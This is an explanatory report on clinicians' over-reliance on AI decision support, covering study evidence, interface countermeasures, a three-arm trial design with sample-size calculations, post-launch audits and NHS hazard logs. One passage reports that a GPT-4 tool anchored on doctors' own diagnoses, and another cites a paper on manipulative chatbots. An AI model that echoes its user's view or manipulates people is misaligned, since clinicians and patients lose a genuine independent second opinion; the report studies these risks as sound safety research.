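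Most of the evidence comes from people judging cases on a screen, but simulations can get closer to practice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes one in which doctors examined a mannequin and reviewed its data while an experimenter played the bedside nurse and asked for a prescription. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors prescribed a dose, saw the AI's advice, and then changed the dose in 105 of 228 trials (46%). That figure combines every scenario, so it measures the advice's influence rather than over-reliance on it.

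Evidence from real care is harder to judge. The systematic review of medical imaging rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. Those eight include prospective deployments and experiments, but also a survey of 97 clinicians on how understandable and trustworthy they found heatmaps. Another of the eight compared three explanation methods among 118 non-experts and found that counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Neither result shows whether a doctor treating a patient would reject a wrong diagnosis.

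## Designing and testing a tool against over-reliance

Clinicians follow wrong advice whether or not a tool explains it, so a team has to guard against over-reliance whatever it decides about explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, reports that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies. Researchers have tried several countermeasures, but some of the best-known evidence on them comes from studies of lay people doing non-medical tasks.

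### Asking for the clinician's answer first

A tool can show its advice only after the doctor has entered her own judgement. This should weaken anchoring, because she forms a view before she sees the advice and has to change her mind openly to follow it when it is wrong.

Radiologists call a similar arrangement second reading. They first read the images without the AI results and then review them with the results, as *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* explains. Many approved products work this way. In concurrent reading, the AI results are on the screen from the start.

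In the best-known experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021), lay people recruited online chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. Karraz and Shahin cite the experiment as a finding about clinicians, which overstates what a study of lay people can show about a hospital.

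A clinical trial points to a drawback. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. One group answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and the other saw the analysis first.

| | Doctor first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 43 | 27 |
| Overall score | 82% | 85% |
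| Average time per case | 688 seconds | 631 seconds |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored with conventional resources alone. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points.

The result doesn't show whether answering first prevents over-reliance, because the researchers didn't plant errors in the AI's advice. The AI alone scored 87%, so any arrangement that made doctors follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. A team that asks for the doctor's answer first may therefore lose some of the benefit of good advice in exchange for protection against bad advice, but the trial measured only the lost benefit.

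In the doctor-first group, seeing the AI's analysis lowered the doctor's score on the diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases (about 8%) and raised it in 52.

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI may have anchored on the doctors' diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor went first, but in only 3% when the AI did. Anchoring makes the AI less useful as a second opinion, but developers can reduce this risk by having a language model complete its analysis before it receives the doctor's answer.

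Patients may prefer doctors to make their own assessment before looking at an AI tool's output. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people judged imaginary consultations from the patient's side, and their aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician made an independent assessment first.

#### When the tool stays silent

Karraz and Shahin argue that such prompts can't protect against a missing alert, because there is no advice to hold back and no moment to ask for the doctor's opinion. This is true of a sepsis tool that runs in the background and interrupts only for high scores. When the tool does send an alert, the alert itself reveals the advice, so it is too late to ask for the doctor's opinion first.

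Their argument goes too far when applied to second reading, though. The radiologist has to read every scan before seeing the AI's marks, including scans on which the AI will mark nothing. A hospital could do something similar for sepsis by asking the doctor to estimate the risk when she admits each patient. Asking at every later update would take far too much time.

### Other prompts that force thought

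A tool can also make the user pause, name an alternative diagnosis or consider why the advice might be wrong. Medicine has used such "diagnostic time-outs" since before modern AI. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the interventions that reduced over-reliance most were often frustrating or cumbersome for users. A hospital that chose its interface by user satisfaction scores would probably reject them.

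These prompts don't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 participants assessed the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three such prompts failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. This is a serious weakness, since those people may need the prompts most. Prompts are also likely to lose their effect with repetition, because a doctor who has to justify 30 decisions a day may start typing the same words each time.

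For the sepsis score, it seems sensible to save prompts for cases where a mistake would do the most harm, such as when a doctor decides not to treat a confused patient because the score is low.

### Making advice cheaper to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) suggest why explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of working it out themselves. If checking takes as long as working it out, they may do neither and accept the advice.

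In five maze-based experiments with 731 lay participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. For example, a route drawn through a large maze lets a person check whether a wall blocks it without searching for a route herself. Fok and Weld make the related argument that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the advice.

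For the sepsis score, "lactate added 15 points" isn't enough, because the doctor still has to find the result and check whether it is recent. The screen could show the value, the time of the sample and the previous result, with a link to the laboratory record. If a language model writes that a patient has no allergies, it could link to the line in the notes that supports this. These links take time to develop and need access to the hospital's records, but they would also help a doctor who had no interest in the model.

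Medicine has little direct evidence for this idea. The boxes that helped doctors find broken ribs fit it well but didn't reliably protect them from wrong advice. A doctor who checks a displayed lactate value still won't learn what information the model lacked, such as the patient's confusion, so the screen should state what the tool doesn't consider.

### Showing how certain the advice is

A certainty display is meant to direct the user's effort to the cases that need it. For this to work, the display must be calibrated, so that about 90% of the recommendations marked as 90% certain are correct.

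The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the closest clinical test, a randomised trial of 72 physicians with AI training. Each physician judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and a traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others, although the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

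This is encouraging evidence from physicians, but the display may not work as well in practice. Its ratings were averages from three other language models. Those models may easily detect errors a researcher inserted into otherwise good advice but be worse at detecting errors ChatGPT makes naturally, because they were trained on similar text and could make the same mistakes. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so a team can't tell which one helped.

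A green light on wrong advice could itself cause over-reliance. The team should therefore count how often the display marks wrong advice as safe, and include some of those cases in its trial.

Clinicians' confidence can't replace a certainty display. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed correctly 62.5% of the time when the tool was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They tended to feel more confident with the tool's help, but their confidence didn't track its accuracy.

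### Withholding advice on unsuitable cases

A tool can withhold its advice when it is likely to be wrong about a patient. Lekadir and colleagues recommend checks for missing values, poor images, patients unlike those in the training data, and implausible outputs. For example, if a sepsis model was trained on adults, the software should not display a score for a child.

Rules based on age or a missing test are easy to implement and dependable. Statistical detectors of unfamiliar patients are less so, and they also withhold good advice. Suppose 1,000 patients include 100 of an unfamiliar kind, and the tool is wrong for 40% of these but only 10% of the rest. A detector that flags 80 of the unfamiliar patients and 50 of the others would withhold 37 wrong recommendations and 93 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well doctors manage without the tool and how many of the 37 wrong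 recommendations they would have followed.

The screen also has to show why there is no score. Clinicians could mistake a blank space for a low risk, which would replace one kind of false reassurance with another. A message such as "No score: this tool has not been tested on patients under 18" avoids this.

### Training

Training is meant to teach users when to doubt a tool. The physicians in the trial in Pakistan took a 20-hour course and still did worse when given flawed advice, and the trial couldn't show whether the course helped. At a hospital with 200 doctors, a course of that length would take 4,000 hours of staff time, which is a lot for an unmeasured benefit.

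Shorter training on the specific tool seems a better use of time. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes an exercise for second-year medical students that combines a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations with practice using a chatbot. A hospital could adapt this by letting doctors work through real cases in which its own tool was wrong.

Designers shouldn't count on doctors to learn a tool's weaknesses from experience. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. The experiments were simpler than practice, with only two possible actions. The researchers also hadn't told participants whether anyone had validated the AI, and they suspect that participants assumed it made no errors. Stating the tool's error rate would at least correct that assumption.

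### Leaving the explanation out

The easiest safeguard against over-reliance is to show no explanation. This removes a source of false reassurance, frees space on the screen and avoids the work of keeping the explanation faithful whenever the model changes.

However, leaving out the explanation doesn't remove over-reliance. In the trials of heatmaps and intensive care doses, AI advice influenced clinicians about as much without an explanation as with one. Clinicians also lose the chance to spot a mistyped value in the explanation, although a plain list of the readings would let them do the same. The case for leaving out the explanation is therefore strongest when the team's own trial shows no benefit from it, and the team still needs other measures against wrong advice.

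### What "Explainability 2" asks a team to test

A team should check that an explanation is correct before showing it to anyone. For this reason, the FUTURE-AI guideline's "Explainability 2" puts computational tests first, such as tests of fidelity to the model, consistency, completeness and sensitivity to noise. A change in a patient's heart rate from 92 to 93, for instance, shouldn't reorder the three inputs listed as most important. The team can combine these tests with the faithfulness tests for its chosen method, and should repeat them after every update to the model.

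The guideline also suggests that expert panels judge whether explanations are clinically meaningful, agree with clinical guidelines and do not point to shortcuts. But a panel may approve an unfaithful explanation because it sounds medically sensible, or reject a faithful one because it shows that the model relies on chest drains. In the second case, the team should repair the model and keep the explanation method that exposed the fault.

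Tests with end users come next and cover satisfaction, confidence and clinical performance. Lekadir and colleagues call this stage qualitative, but finding out whether doctors catch more mistakes requires quantitative data. To assess over-reliance, they suggest measuring changes in confidence and comparing performance with and without the AI tool. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the explanation, so the team also needs a group that receives the tool's advice without an explanation.

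### A trial with three arms

The sepsis team could randomly assign doctors to one of three groups:

1. no AI
2. the score and a recommendation
3. the score, the recommendation and the explanation

All three groups judge the same cases on the screen they would use on the ward, with a realistic time limit. Each doctor sees ten cases. In the two AI groups, the advice is wrong for two of the ten cases.

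The team should take the wrong advice from the model's own mistakes where possible, and show it with the explanations the software actually produced, not neater ones made by hand. The test should include errors that the explanation could reveal, such as one caused by a mistyped blood pressure, and errors that it couldn't, such as one caused by a patient's confusion that was never entered into the model.

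Participants also shouldn't know that the trial is about wrong advice, or they will check more than usual. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is a useful model. The participants who read the scans didn't know the study's design, and they first saw five examples of correct AI findings so that they would trust the tool. Researchers who withhold the purpose should explain it afterwards, so that nobody leaves with a false idea of the tool's accuracy.

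The main result is the share of wrong-advice cases in which the doctor's final decision matches the advice, compared between groups 2 and 3. Group 1 shows how often doctors make the same mistake without AI. Suppose doctors wrongly withhold antibiotics in 15% of these cases without AI, 40% with the advice alone, and 30% with the advice and an explanation. The advice then added 25 percentage points of error, and the explanation removed 10 of them.

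This comparison doesn't require a first answer from each doctor, because randomisation makes the groups similar. Asking for one might itself reduce over-reliance, so the trial should ask for it only if the finished tool will also ask for it.

The team should also record confidence, trust, time taken and the decisions people make when the tool's advice is right. The scoping review found only five studies that measured performance, attitudes and decisions together, so it is hard to tell why a tool helped or failed.

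#### How many clinicians the trial needs

To compare two proportions, p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of decisions in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p is the average of p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the explanation had no effect, the trial would have a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a difference of the expected size, at 80%.

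To detect a fall from 40% to 30%, the numbers are:

n = (1.322 + 0.565)² / 0.10² ≈ 356

Each group therefore needs about 356 decisions on wrong advice. At two per doctor, that is 178 doctors per group.

But this is too few, because decisions by the same doctor aren't independent. A doctor who follows one wrong score is more likely to follow another. To allow for this, the team multiplies the number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong-advice cases per doctor and ρ measures how alike one doctor's decisions are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The table uses a ρ of 0.2 for illustration, but the team should estimate its own value in a pilot.

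| Wrong-advice cases per doctor | All cases per doctor, if a fifth have wrong advice | Wrong-advice decisions per group | Doctors per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 356 | 356 |
| 2 | 10 | 428 | 214 |
| 4 | 20 | 570 | 143 |
| 8 | 40 | 855 | 107 |

If each doctor sees two cases with wrong advice, the three groups need 642 doctors in total. Using four such cases would reduce the total to 429, but each doctor would have to judge 20 patients, and tired participants might check less carefully than they would on a ward.

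Smaller effects require much larger samples. Detecting a fall from 40% to 35% would take about 1,470 decisions per group, before allowing for repeated answers. A small trial that finds no significant harm from an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is safe.

The trial also needs a variety of cases. If all 642 doctors see the same two wrong scores, the trial will measure precisely how they respond to those two scores but reveal little about how they respond to other mistakes. The team should draw each doctor's cases from a larger pool and account for differences between cases in the analysis.

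The team can use the same trial to check whether the explanation makes doctors reject good advice. With 214 doctors per group, each seeing eight cases where the tool's advice is right, each group makes 1,712 decisions on such cases. If about 85% of these decisions are correct and ρ is again 0.2, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of roughly ±3.7 points. The team should decide in advance how much accuracy it would give up on these cases to catch more of the tool's errors.

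### What to record after launch

Doctors may use the tool differently once they have worked with it for months, so the team has to keep measuring. Lekadir and colleagues recommend logging user actions, the tool's inputs and outputs, and clinical decisions. To study over-reliance, the log also needs:

- the versions of the model and the explanation method
- whether the explanation was on the screen, and whether the user opened it
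- when the user saw the advice and when she made her decision
- whether she followed or overrode the advice, and her reason if she gave one
- cases in which the tool gave no alert or withheld its advice

Usage logs can be misleading if users choose when to use the tool. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists who could see the AI's initial prediction in their worklist. Some used the AI-supported viewer to read the examinations marked "normal" and then switched to other software for the rest, partly because it was more convenient when discussing cases with colleagues. In a simple comparison of the two viewers, results that came from easier cases would have been attributed to the AI. The researchers changed their analysis after learning about this from the radiologists.

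#### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

The override rate is the share of recommendations that users reject. If it falls from 20% to 10% in a year, doctors may have learned to accept good advice, or they may have stopped checking it. The following invented figures are for a tool that gives 1,000 recommendations in each period and is wrong in 100 of them.

| | At launch | A year later, better judgement | A year later, less checking |
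|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations overridden | 140 of 900 | 40 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Override rate | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of wrong recommendations followed | 40% | 40% | 90% |

The log can't be used to tell the last two columns apart, because it doesn't record which recommendations were wrong. An improved model could also lower the override rate by making fewer mistakes.

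Audits can provide the missing information. Specialists review a random sample of cases and decide what the right recommendation would have been, without seeing what the doctor did or the tool's output, which could anchor them too. For sepsis, a panel should settle disputed cases, and the sample must include patients for whom the tool raised no alert. Otherwise, the audit would miss the same errors that incident reports are likely to miss.

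A random sample of cases will contain few of the tool's mistakes. If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, an audit of 200 patients will find about 20 wrong recommendations. If doctors followed 40% of those, the true share could be about 21 percentage points higher or lower. The team can find more errors by also reviewing patients who are more likely to have had one, such as those who went to intensive care after a low score. It must analyse these extra cases separately or weight them, because they aren't typical.

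#### When to redesign or remove the explanation

The team should set its limits before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the design. For the sepsis score, reasonable rules might be:

- Remove the explanation at once if it fails a faithfulness test, for example after a model update, and restore it only when it passes.
- Investigate if audits show doctors following wrong advice at least 10 percentage points more often than in the trial.
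- Redesign the display if reviews of serious incidents repeatedly find that doctors relied on a reason that was irrelevant or incomplete.
- Repeat the user tests if the tool moves to a new group of users or patients.

The 10-point limit is only an example, and the audits must be large enough to detect such a change. A rise doesn't prove that the explanation caused it. To test this, the hospital could hide the explanation on some randomly chosen wards for a few months and compare audited decisions with those on the other wards. If doctors follow wrong scores just as often without the explanation, removing it everywhere won't solve the problem, and the team should change how or when it presents the score itself.

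### Putting over-reliance in a hazard log

A hazard log lists the ways a system could harm patients, the measures to control each one, and the evidence that those measures work. The NHS safety standard DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health software to keep one, and DCB0160 requires the same of organisations that use the software.

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, a 2025 preprint by Robert Gigiu, an independent researcher and nurse, proposes adding evidence from explanations to these logs. It is not NHS policy. In its simulated example, a SHAP summary showed that a sepsis model gave too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The model might therefore miss patients with unusual symptoms, and this risk was logged as a hazard. The imagined developers then retrained the model and planned regular checks for changes in its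 explanations.

That hazard is a fault in the model, but the proposal also allows for "interpretive or cognitive risks" that emerge when clinicians try the tool. Over-reliance fits this description. An entry for the sepsis score might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A doctor accepts a falsely low score and delays treatment |
| Possible causes | She sees the score before examining the patient; the explanation lists normal readings and makes the score look justified; the absence of an alert reassures her |
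| Possible harm | Untreated sepsis, organ failure or death |
| Controls | Doctor's own estimate on admission; statement of what the model doesn't consider; times of all readings; no score for untested groups |
| Evidence | Share of wrong scores followed in the three-arm trial; results of audits |
| Remaining risk | Rated after the trial, and again after each audit |
| Responsible person | The hospital's clinical safety officer |
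| Next review | In six months, or after a model update or serious incident |

Gigiu acknowledges that nobody has tested the proposal in a working NHS service, and he says that explanations should complement other safety tests, not replace them. He assumes that contextual and actionable explanations help to mitigate automation bias, but the clinical trials give little support for this. A hospital that adopts the format should therefore list the explanation among the possible causes of over-reliance. It should also list the explanation as a risk control only if its own trial shows that doctors who see it follow fewer wrong scores.
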